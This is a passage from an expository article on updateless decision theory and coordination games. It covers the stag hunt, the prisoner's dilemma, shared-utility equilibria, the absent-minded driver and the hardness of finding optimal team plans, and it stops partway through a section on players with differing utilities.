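# The stag hunt and shared-utility coordination games in updateless decision theory

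## The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice under which an agent should follow the policy judged best before any observations are made. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 February 2018, Vladimir Slepnev argued that an agent can use UDT without assuming that the other players use it, as long as all the players share one utility function. He added that a modest generalisation also solves the stag hunt, a two-player game in which the best result requires trust. In the comments, Abram Demski agreed about the stag hunt and remarked that differing utilities are essential to the prisoner's dilemma but not really to the stag hunt.

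Decision theory deals with a single agent who has beliefs and aims and must choose an option. Game theory deals with several agents whose results depend on each other's choices, and it often allows several outcomes with no agreed way to choose among them. Slepnev described his contribution as "finding the natural boundaries of decision theory within game theory". He thought that some games with many players, though not the prisoner's dilemma, need only the reasoning of a single agent making a single plan.

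### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Everyone in a party hunting deer understands that he must keep to his post, but if a hare runs past one of the hunters, he will chase it without a second thought. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) noted that Rousseau leaves out many details, such as what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, and turned the story into a game by supplying them. Each of two hunters chooses stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to one player, Row, and the second is the payoff to the other, Column.

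| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player can use a pure strategy, choosing stag or hare outright, or a mixed strategy, randomising between them with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter would gain by switching to hare, so neither of these outcomes is an equilibrium. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, both stag and both hare.

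There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose Column hunts stag with probability $p$. Row then expects $4p$ from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and the two are equal when

$$4p = 3, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4, neither can do better by changing, since both actions have an expected payoff of exactly 3. This equilibrium is poor because each hunter gets 3 on average, which a hare would have given them for certain. They bring home a stag 9 times in 16, and one of them comes back with nothing 6 times in 16. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if Row comes to think Column is even slightly more likely than 3/4 to hunt stag, Row should hunt stag every time.

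A hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other hunter does too is at least 3/4.

Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium to choose or expect, and two natural criteria for it disagree in the stag hunt. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Both players hunting stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4, while the other two equilibria give each player 3. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Against such an opponent, stag has an expected payoff of $\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 2$ and hare has a payoff of 3, so both players hunting hare is risk-dominant.

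The argument for risk dominance rests on a principle of indifference, which says that a hunter with no information about the other should treat both of the other's choices as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this only a "putative" principle of rationality, and the caution seems right, because a hunter usually knows something about the other, if only that the other sees the same payoff table. Maximin, a still more cautious rule, has each player choose the action with the best worst case, which is again hare. The same entry objects that maximin makes sense against an opponent who wants the player to do badly, which a fellow stag hunter does not. Skyrms took a middle position, that rational players may well coordinate on the stag but need a measure of trust to do it.

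The clash between the two criteria also depends on the numbers. If a share of the stag were worth $R$ instead of 4, the threshold would be $3/R$. For any $R$ above 6, hunting stag would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, and the game would still be a stag hunt with the same two pure equilibria. The payoffs 4, 3 and 0 make for a hard case, and more hunters would make it harder. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs all $n$ hunters, and each of the others stays at his post independently with probability $q$, then hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare only if $q^{\,n-1}$ is at least 3/4. With ten hunters $q$ has to be about 0.97, and with a thousand it has to be about 0.9997.

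This difficulty arises only because neither player knows the other's choice. If Row moves first and Column sees the move, Column will follow Row to the stag because a payoff of 4 is better than 3, and Row, knowing this, will hunt the stag.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the other suspect, and informing is called defecting.

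| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does, and the same holds for Column. Suppose again that Column cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating is worth $3p$ to Row, and defecting is worth $4p + (1-p) = 3p + 1$, which is exactly 1 more at every value of $p$. Row therefore doesn't need to know $p$, whereas the stag hunter needed to know whether it was above 3/4.

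Mutual defection is thus the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, and it gives each player 1, when mutual cooperation would give each 3. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off. Mutual defection is therefore not Pareto-optimal. Mutual cooperation is, but it is not an equilibrium.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ in the order of four payoffs. Each player gets $R$ when both cooperate (or hunt stag) and $P$ when both defect (or hunt hare), while a lone defector gets $T$ and a lone cooperator gets $S$. A prisoner's dilemma has $T > R > P > S$. A stag hunt has $R$ above both $T$ and $P$, with $P$ still above $S$. Because $R$ exceeds $T$ in a stag hunt, a player who is sure of the other's cooperation has no reason to defect. Letting the players move in turn therefore solves the stag hunt, as above, but in a prisoner's dilemma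 the second player would answer cooperation with defection, and the first player, foreseeing this, defects too. Hume described two farmers who lose their harvests in this way, each unwilling to help the other first.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms showed this with slightly different payoffs, but the same calculation works here. Suppose that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, which gives 2.5 expected rounds, and that players have only two strategies. One is to always defect. The other, "trigger", is to cooperate until the other player defects and defect from then on. Two trigger players expect $3 \times 2.5 = 7.5$ each. A constant defector facing a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5.5, while the trigger player expects 1.5. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. Trigger is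 therefore the best reply to trigger (7.5 against 5.5), and constant defection is the best reply to constant defection (2.5 against 1.5), as in a stag hunt. Skyrms thinks the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem without solving it. If he is right, a theory that handles the stag hunt but fails on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma would still cover much of what people want from a theory of cooperation.

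### What it means to share a utility function

The numbers in both tables are utilities. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that option. Hunting stag has an expected utility of $4p$ because it yields 4 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

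Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that the usual justifications of expected utility theory begin with an agent's preferences among acts and derive utilities from them. On this approach, utilities represent a player's preferences, not amounts of something the player receives, such as meat or money. Their unit and zero point are therefore arbitrary. Doubling all of Row's utilities, or adding 10 to each, would not change any of Row's choices.

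Two players have the same utility function when they assign the same number to every outcome, if necessary after changing the unit and zero point of one player's scale. An "outcome" here is a full account of what happens, including who ends up with what. If Row comes home with a hare and Column with nothing, Row values that outcome at 3 and Column values it at 0. Because they value the same outcome differently, the stag hunt in the table is not a shared-utility game, even though both hunters fare equally well whenever they make the same choice.

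Now suppose the hunters are filling a common pot and care only about how much the village eats. One of them still carries a hare and the other still carries nothing, but both now value that outcome equally. Players can therefore share a utility function even when they receive different amounts. Nor does receiving the same amount guarantee a shared utility function, since two people who each get ten coins can value that outcome quite differently if one of them mainly wanted to get more than the other.

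Slepnev excluded the prisoner's dilemma from his basic argument because the players assign different utilities to the same outcome (when Row alone defects, Row gets 4 and Column gets 0). The stag hunt in the table is excluded for the same reason. He covered it with his generalisation, which allows different utility functions as long as some group of players can jointly enforce the highest possible expected utility for each of its members. Demski's remark suggests another approach, which is to replace the stag hunt with a version in which the players' utilities agree and claim that nothing important is lost.

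### Policies and the two versions of UDT

A policy specifies an action for everything the agent might observe. Most of the time it makes no difference whether an agent picks the best policy in advance or the best act at each step. Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which it does. A stranger who predicts people's behaviour very reliably tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks the agent for 10 dollars. On heads he pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if he predicts that the agent would have handed over the 10 on tails. The policy of paying is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(100) - \tfrac{1}{2}(10) = 45$ dollars on average, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent who has just seen tails and considers only what is best from here on will refuse, because paying loses 10 dollars and gains nothing. UDT picks the best policy in advance, so an agent following it pays.

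Wei Dai set out the first version of the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to August 2009, and published a correction in February 2010. Tyrrell McAllister formalized both versions in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent is an algorithm that receives an input $X$ and returns an output $Y$. It has preferences about how certain programs run, one of which might describe its world, and $E$ is one complete way they might all run. Its utility function $U$ assigns a number to each $E$. It also has what Dai called a mathematical intuition, $M$, which gives the probability of each $E$ supposing the algorithm behaves in a certain way.

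The first version, UDT1.0, works as follows.

1. Receive the input $X$.
2. For each possible output $Y$, compute the expected utility of returning $Y$ on input $X$:
$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X, Y, E)\, U(E).$$
3. Return the output with the highest value.

The agent uses the input $X$ only to identify which of its responses it is now choosing. It never uses $X$ to rule anything out, so the sum still includes histories in which the agent received some other input. A UDT1.0 agent therefore pays the stranger, because after tails it still counts the 100 dollars that the stranger hands over on heads.

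Dai then noticed that UDT1.0 can fail when two copies of an agent receive different inputs and must coordinate their answers. UDT1.1 deals with this by choosing the answers for all inputs at once.

1. Set the input aside. For each mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs that the algorithm might implement, compute
$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f, E)\, U(E).$$
2. Find the mapping $f^*$ for which $EU(f)$ is highest.
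3. On input $X$, return $f^*(X)$.

The first two steps do not depend on the input, so the agent only has to carry them out once. However, UDT1.1 has to compare more candidates than UDT1.0. With two possible outputs and ten possible inputs, UDT1.0 compares 2 options each time it chooses, while UDT1.1 compares 1,024 mappings.

UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 can choose differently in a simple example. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and then asks for either 10 or 20 dollars. The experimenter simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays the requested sum only if the two requests match. UDT1.1 compares the four possible mappings from coin results to requests. Asking for 20 either way is worth 20, asking for 10 either way is worth 10, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing, so UDT1.1 asks for 20. A UDT1.0 agent that has seen heads must estimate what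 it would ask for after tails. Let $q$ be the probability that it would ask for 20, and suppose that the agent's mathematical intuition treats the two answers as independent. Asking for 20 is then worth $20q$ and asking for 10 is worth $10(1-q)$. If $q$ is below 1/3, the agent asks for 10. It reasons the same way after tails, so it is right to expect a request for 10 there. The agent is in effect playing a coordination game with itself, and it gets 10 dollars when it could have had 20.

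Much here depends on the mathematical intuition, $M$, and McAllister notes that Dai does not explain precisely how it works. A UDT1.0 agent whose $M$ treated its two answers as certain to match would have asked for 20. Slepnev preferred a version that used proofs instead of probabilities. In his account, a UDT1.0 agent looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that receive observation X take this action, I get this much utility", and a UDT1.1 agent looks for similar statements about whole mappings. He and Demski, who was thinking in terms of probabilities, later disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds.

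In the plain stag hunt, it hardly matters which version of UDT the hunters use. They observe nothing before they choose, so a policy is a single action. If Row knows that Column runs the same algorithm on the same input, choosing stag means that both choose stag, so Row compares 4 with 3 and chooses stag. The same reasoning yields cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives 1. But if Column is a stranger whose choice does not depend on Row's algorithm, $M$ has to supply a probability $p$ that Column hunts stag, and Row again compares $4p$ with 3. Slepnev had told people for years that UDT was unusable in real life because it required proving detailed theorems about other people's minds. He tried to avoid this requirement with his argument about shared utility functions.

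## Why the best joint plan is an equilibrium when utilities are shared

In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev claimed that if all the players in a game have the same utility function, then everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium that gives every player their highest possible expected utility. Economists had known the core of this for decades. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit it to a 1972 work by Marschak and Radner on team theory, the branch of economics that studies groups with a common goal. The proof is short, but it doesn't quite cover one of Slepnev's three examples. The converse is false, since an equilibrium need not be the best joint plan.

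### The proof

Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, give a convenient general setting. Nature picks a world $w$ with probability $\Pr(w)$. Each player $i$ makes an observation $o_i(w)$ and then takes the action that their policy $S_i$ assigns to it. The payoff $u$ depends on the world and on everyone's actions, and it is the same for all players. A joint plan $S = (S_1, \dots, S_n)$ consists of one policy for each player, and its expected utility is

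$$EU(S) = \sum_w \Pr(w)\, u\big(w, S_1(o_1(w)), \dots, S_n(o_n(w))\big).$$

The argument has three steps.

1. If there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, there are finitely many joint plans, so at least one of them, $S^*$, has the highest expected utility.
2. If player $i$ alone switches to some other policy, the result is another joint plan, and its expected utility is at most $EU(S^*)$.
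3. Player $i$'s utility is the common utility, so player $i$ has not gained. The same goes for every other player, and $S^*$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Randomising cannot improve on $S^*$, because the expected utility of a randomised plan is an average of the expected utilities of deterministic plans, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. $S^*$ is also Pareto-optimal, since any plan better for one player would be better for all of them.

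Only step 3 requires shared utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, 3 + 3 = 6. If Row defects, the total falls to 4 but Row's own payoff rises from 3 to 4. When utilities are shared, no player can gain at the others' expense.

A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that no player can gain by changing their policy in advance. Under the best joint plan, a player who moves only once also has no reason to deviate after making an observation. The plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each observation that player might make, weighted by probability. If another action were better after one observation, with the other players' policies held fixed, changing the policy at that observation alone would raise the average above its maximum.

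### Psy-Kosh's charity problem

Slepnev's second example, which comes from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh, seems to contradict this. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* discusses the following version. Ten people who all want money to go to the same charity sit in separate rooms. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and on tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether they are a decider but nothing about the others, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", he donates $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", he donates $700 either way. If they disagree, he donates nothing.

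Beforehand, the group would compare an expected donation of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 550$ dollars for "yea" with 700 for "nay", and choose "nay". Mixed groups do worse. For example, one "yea" policy and nine "nay" policies give an expected donation of 355 dollars.

But a person who learns that they are a decider has evidence that the coin landed tails. Nine people in ten become deciders if the coin lands tails and only one in ten if it lands heads, so the probability of tails is now 90%. "Yea" seems to be worth $0.9(1000) + 0.1(100) = 910$ dollars, and "nay" is still worth 700.

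The 90% figure is right. The mistake is in what the decider assumes about the others. The table gives the expected donation in dollars, as calculated by someone who has just learned that they are a decider.

| | Any other deciders say "yea" | Any other deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| **This decider says "yea"** | 910 | 10 |
| **This decider says "nay"** | 70 | 700 |

If the others are following the plan, the right-hand column applies, and this decider should say "nay" because 700 is better than 10. Updating on the evidence gives no reason to depart from the plan, as the proof implies. The argument for "yea" is based on comparing 910 with 700, which are in different columns. This comparison is only relevant if all the deciders switch together, but the probabilities used are those of one decider alone.

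On tails, nine people each make this calculation about one joint decision, so the calculation counts the tails case nine times. One commenter in the thread suggested giving each decider an equal share of the responsibility. "Yea" is then worth $0.9(1000/9) + 0.1(100) = 110$ and "nay" is worth $0.9(700/9) + 0.1(700) = 140$, in the same ratio as 550 to 700.

Another commenter changed the story so that the deciders have rocks in their rooms and an outsider makes the decision after opening one door. If the outsider picks a door at random and finds a rock, the probability of tails is 90% and saying "yea" really is worth 910 dollars on average. The outsider can say "yea" after finding a rock and "nay" after finding none. The ten people in the rooms can't follow this policy, because on heads the one person whose answer counts has always learned that they are a decider.

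The left-hand column shows that a decider who knew the others would say "yea" should say "yea" too. "Nay" is therefore right only for a decider who has reason to expect the others to say "nay".

### Wei Dai's two copies

Dai had noticed much earlier that agents with identical preferences can still face a coordination problem. In *SSA and game theory*, a mailing list message, Dai (2002) wrote that he had reasoned incorrectly about copies of a person because he had left out game theory. He explained that he needed it because the copies' decisions interacted, even though the copies had the same preferences.

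A problem of this kind led him from UDT1.0 to UDT1.1. Two copies of an agent receive different numbers, 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and they win a prize only if they choose differently. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to both. There are four mappings from numbers to options.

| Answer on receiving 1 | Answer on receiving 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
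| B | A | 10 |
| B | B | 0 |

A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings and picks one of the two that are worth 10. Both are equilibria, because if one copy alone changed its answer, the two answers would match and the copies would lose the prize. The copies still have to pick the same mapping, so they need a common way of breaking ties. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, explains that, in general, treating a shared-utility game as one planner's problem preserves the best attainable value but doesn't determine which of several best plans each agent will follow.

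A UDT1.0 agent that receives 1 considers only its answer to 1. If it expects its counterpart to choose A with probability $q$, then A is worth $10(1-q)$ and B is worth $10q$. At $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ it is indifferent, and if both copies break the tie the same way, for example by taking the first option listed, they choose the same option and win nothing. A mathematical intuition that happened to link the two answers correctly would prevent this, but UDT1.0 has no step that supplies one.

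The numbers help only because they let the copies act differently while following the same policy. Without them, two identical copies could do no better than each toss a coin and win half the time.

### The absent-minded driver

Slepnev's remaining example has only one person in it. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997. A driver on the way home will come to two intersections that look exactly alike, and on reaching one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at any intersection he comes to, his expected utility is

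$$EU(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope is $4 - 6p$, so the best policy is to continue with probability 2/3. This policy is worth 4/3, compared with 0 for always exiting and 1 for always continuing.

Randomising never helped in the proof above, but it helps here because the driver has to treat the two intersections alike. If he could tell them apart, he would continue at the first, exit at the second and get 4. Slepnev concluded that ordinary expected utility maximisation is UDT restricted to a single player who forgets nothing, and that a forgetful player, like a team, needs full UDT.

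To fit the driver into a theorem about equilibria, we can treat him at each intersection as a separate player. But then step 2 of the proof fails, because changing his behaviour at only one intersection produces a plan that treats the intersections differently, and he compared only plans that treat them the same. So even though 2/3 is the best uniform policy, it does not immediately follow that he would gain nothing by changing his behaviour only at the intersection he is at.

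The missing argument is in Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), which Demski linked to in his first reply to Slepnev. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by its effects and holds everything else fixed, including its own choices elsewhere. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) defines the self-indication assumption (SIA) as reasoning as if one were randomly selected from all the observers one might be. In Taylor's setting, this means weighting each situation by the number of times the agent expects to be in it.

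A driver whose policy is to continue with probability 2/3 always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3. When he finds himself at an intersection, he therefore assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first and 2/5 to its being the second. He then considers changing his action at this intersection only.

- If he exits, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an expected $\tfrac{3}{5}(0) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4) = \tfrac{8}{5}$.
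- If he continues from the first intersection, his policy at the second gives him $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(4) = 2$. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The expected value is $\tfrac{3}{5}(2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(1) = \tfrac{8}{5}$.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his policy. (The figure is 8/5 and not 4/3 because this calculation gives extra weight to trips with two intersections. That does no harm, since he uses it only to compare two actions.)

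Taylor showed that this is no coincidence. The theorem covers any agent without memory that moves through a series of states, sees something in each and acts on what it currently sees, as long as the expected number of steps is finite. Let $F(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ there and following the policy everywhere else. If the agent shifts a small amount of probability from action $b$ to action $a$ whenever it makes observation $o$, its expected utility changes at the rate

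$$\sum_{s \text{ showing } o} F(s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big].$$

If the agent sometimes takes $b$ and this sum is positive, shifting slightly towards $a$ would improve the policy, so the policy was not the best one. Every action the agent sometimes takes under the best policy is therefore also best according to CDT with SIA probabilities. For the driver, the sum is $(4 - 3p) + p(1 - 4) = 4 - 6p$, the slope found above.

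The theorem also applies to counterfactual mugging if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. An agent that hears the request for 10 dollars may, with equal probability, be the real one after tails or the copy after heads. Paying costs 10 dollars in the first case and brings in 100 in the second, so even a causal decision theorist pays. Taylor left open what happens when the agent and environment are harder to separate, for example when the agent simulates the predictor.

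### Teams whose members act alike

Emmons and colleagues proved a similar result for teams. They call a plan symmetric if players in interchangeable positions use the same policy, and they showed that a symmetric plan is a Nash equilibrium if no small symmetric change can improve it. Suppose one player could gain by switching to action $a$. If all the interchangeable players shift a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ towards $a$, the chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The team gains on average when exactly one changes, and for small enough $\varepsilon$ this gain outweighs any loss from the other cases. The small symmetric change would therefore improve the plan, which contradicts the assumption that none could.

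The driver's problem becomes a team game if two drivers, A and B, take one intersection each, with chance deciding who gets which. If they continue with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, their common expected utility is

$$2(p_A + p_B) - 3p_A p_B.$$

When $p_B$ is 2/3, this equals 4/3 whatever A does, so A cannot gain by changing. But if A always continues and B always exits, the team gets 2. Slepnev's phrase "highest possible expected utility" therefore needs a qualification here, because 4/3 is the highest value only for players who cannot assign themselves different roles.

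In an example from the same paper, two identical self-driving taxis serve one group of passengers going home and another going to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If the taxis must use the same policy and have nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other's coin makes both destinations equally good.

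Aiming for the best unrestricted plan can even be a mistake. In another example, ten robots get 1 if they all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chose $b$ with probability 1/10 and $c$ the rest of the time, exactly one would choose $b$ in only about 39% of cases, so robots following a common policy should all choose $a$.

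These equilibria are stable only in a limited sense. If one taxi starts to favour home even slightly, the other should always go to work. Emmons and colleagues showed that, in a broad class of games, a locally best symmetric plan is stable under small joint departures only if it involves no randomising. In games they generated with random payoffs, the best symmetric plan they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. Their theorem still holds approximately when utilities differ slightly. If the players' payoffs agree to within $\varepsilon$, a player can gain at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ by deviating, where the multiple depends on the game.

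### Equilibria that are worse than the best plan

Every best joint plan is an equilibrium, but many equilibria are worse than the best plan. In Psy-Kosh's problem, one such equilibrium is for all ten people to plan to say "yea". The expected donation is then 550 dollars, and it falls to 130 if one of them switches to "nay", so nobody would switch alone. All ten would do better by switching together.

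The same thing can happen to a single person. Change the driver's payoffs so that exiting at the first intersection is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0 and continuing past both is worth 2. His expected utility is now

$$EU(p) = (1-p) + 0 \cdot p(1-p) + 2p^2 = 1 - p + 2p^2.$$

Always continuing is the best policy and gives him 2. But suppose his policy is always to exit. Then any intersection he finds himself at must be the first. If he continues there while holding his behaviour at the other intersection fixed, he will exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. So he exits, and his policy passes Taylor's test even though it is worth half as much as the best one. The gap can be arbitrarily large, since a driver who reasoned this way would still exit if continuing past both intersections were worth 1,000.

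Splitting the driver into A and B as before gives the following common payoffs, averaged over who gets which intersection.

| | B continues | B exits |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 2 | 1/2 |
| **A exits** | 1/2 | 1 |

This game is a stag hunt because continuing together is best, exiting together is second best, and continuing alone is worse than either. It also has a mixed equilibrium at $p = \tfrac{1}{4}$, where the expected utility is 7/8, the lowest that any uniform policy can give. A policy that passes Taylor's test can therefore be the worst uniform policy as well as the best. In one respect this game is easier than the hunters' game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, because A should continue if B is more than 25% likely to do so, whereas a hunter had to be 75% sure of the other hunter. This lower threshold makes continuing together the risk-dominant equilibrium.

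UDT1.0 avoids this trap. Both intersections give the driver the same input, so he chooses for both when he chooses a response to that input, and he compares 2 with 1. The trap affects an agent who holds his other choices fixed, and a UDT1.0 agent is in a similar position whenever his other choices are responses to different inputs. This was Demski's first objection to Slepnev. He wrote that you "can fail stag hunt", because players who decide unilaterally, on the basis of some Nash equilibrium, may be in a poor one, and he thought this made the approach more like UDT1.0 than UDT1.1.

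The objection is correct about equilibria in general, but Slepnev had picked out the equilibrium that gives everyone the most. The proof shows that players at that equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but not that players who merely avoid unilateral mistakes will reach it.

In practice, agents that share a utility function often fail to find the best joint plan. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) discusses a procedure in which team members take turns improving their own policies while the others' stay fixed. It always ends in a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best plan. Sokota and colleagues also tested learning algorithms on six very small team games modelled on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Of five methods in which the agents learned more or less independently, the three best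 solved four games each, one solved three, and one solved only one.

A sixth method solved all six by using an imaginary coordinator who sees only public information and gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. The players don't need a real coordinator, because each can run an identical copy of the imaginary one on the same public information. The coordinator chooses mappings from observations to actions for a team, roughly as UDT1.1 does for a single agent with many possible inputs.

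### The cost of finding the best plan

Choosing whole mappings from observations to actions takes a lot of computation. Given a list of every joint plan's payoff, one pass through the list finds the best plan, but the list is usually far longer than the description of the game. Suppose two players each have ten possible observations and two actions. There are 100 pairs of observations and 4 pairs of actions, so 400 numbers describe the payoffs. But each player has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies, so together they have 1,048,576 joint plans.

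Chu and Halpern showed that, for a game described by its tree of moves, deciding whether some joint plan achieves a given expected utility is NP-complete, so no shortcut is likely to work in general. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves them quickly in every case. The result holds even with only two players who move once each after a single chance event.

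Their proof turns the logic puzzle 3SAT into a game. The puzzle is to assign truth values to variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true". In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its three alternatives. The first player sees only the variable in that alternative and gives it a truth value. The second player sees only the clause and names one of its alternatives. Both get 3 if the second player names the alternative that chance picked and the first player's truth value makes it true. Otherwise, both get 0.

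The second player names the right alternative a third of the time, so the players' expected utility is at most $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$. They reach this maximum only if the first player's policy satisfies every clause. Anyone who could always find the best joint plan quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

The difficulty comes from combining chance with separate observations. Without the chance event, the players can find the best outcome in the tree and follow the path to it. If both players see everything, they can work out the best action for each case separately. But when each player must use the same action in several situations that the other player can tell apart, their policies become interdependent.

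Chu and Halpern note that even finding a plan within a fixed fraction of the best is NP-complete. Emmons and colleagues describe finding the best symmetric plan as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. For teams that act over many steps, Sokota and colleagues report that computing even an approximately optimal plan is NEXP-complete, so provably no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

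The stag hunt has only four joint plans, so the best one is easy to find. In larger games, a team may be unable to find the best plan, even though the proof shows that it is stable. Its members may then have to rely on local improvements, which can leave them in a worse equilibrium, like the one in which everyone hunts hare.

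## Extending the rule to players with different utilities

The proof relies on shared utility at only one step, to guarantee that no player can gain at the others' expense. At the end of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev suggested that players with different utility functions could sometimes have the same guarantee, if some subset of them could "jointly enforce their highest possible expected utilities". UDT doesn't support decisions of this kind because it maximises a single utility function, but he felt that making them "should be a no-brainer".

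The suggestion distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma, but it also admits a few games in which the right choice is far from obvious. Demski later argued that it excludes most real stag hunts.

### The enforcement condition

Slepnev gave no formal definition, so the wording here is a reconstruction. Let $M_i$ be the highest expected utility that player $i$ gets under any joint plan. In a game without chance events, this is simply player $i$'s largest payoff in the table. A group $C$ meets the enforcement condition if its members have a joint strategy $S_C$ such that

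$$EU_i(S_C, S_{-C}) = M_i \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } C \text{ and every } S_{-C},$$

where $S_{-C}$ stands for the strategies of everyone outside the group. Each member gets the best result the game has to offer them, whatever the outsiders do. If the group includes everyone, there are no outsiders, and the condition only requires a joint plan that is best for every player at once.

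Robert Aumann (1961) studied guarantees of this kind in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. He distinguished two senses in which a group can secure a given list of payoffs for its members. In the stronger sense, the group has one strategy that secures them whatever the outsiders do. In the weaker sense, the group has a reply to each of the outsiders' strategies that secures them, but different strategies may require different replies.

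The two senses can differ for ordinary payoffs, but not for the highest ones. Suppose the outsiders randomise, giving each of their possible joint actions a positive probability. No payoff to a member exceeds $M_i$, so the member's average can equal $M_i$ only if the member gets $M_i$ in every case. A reply that gives each member an average of $M_i$ against these outsiders therefore gives each member $M_i$ whatever the outsiders do. For the same reason, the group never needs to randomise.

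No other outcome of the game gives any member of such a group a higher payoff, so none of them can gain by abandoning the plan, alone or with others. The outsiders can then settle on an equilibrium among themselves (every finite game has one if players may randomise), and the result is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. A group that meets the condition is safe from outsiders, but each member still relies on the other members to follow the plan.

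### Which games pass

In the stag hunt, both hunters get their highest payoff, 4, when they hunt stag together, so the pair meets the condition. A single hunter does not, because a hunter who goes for the stag may do so alone and get 0.

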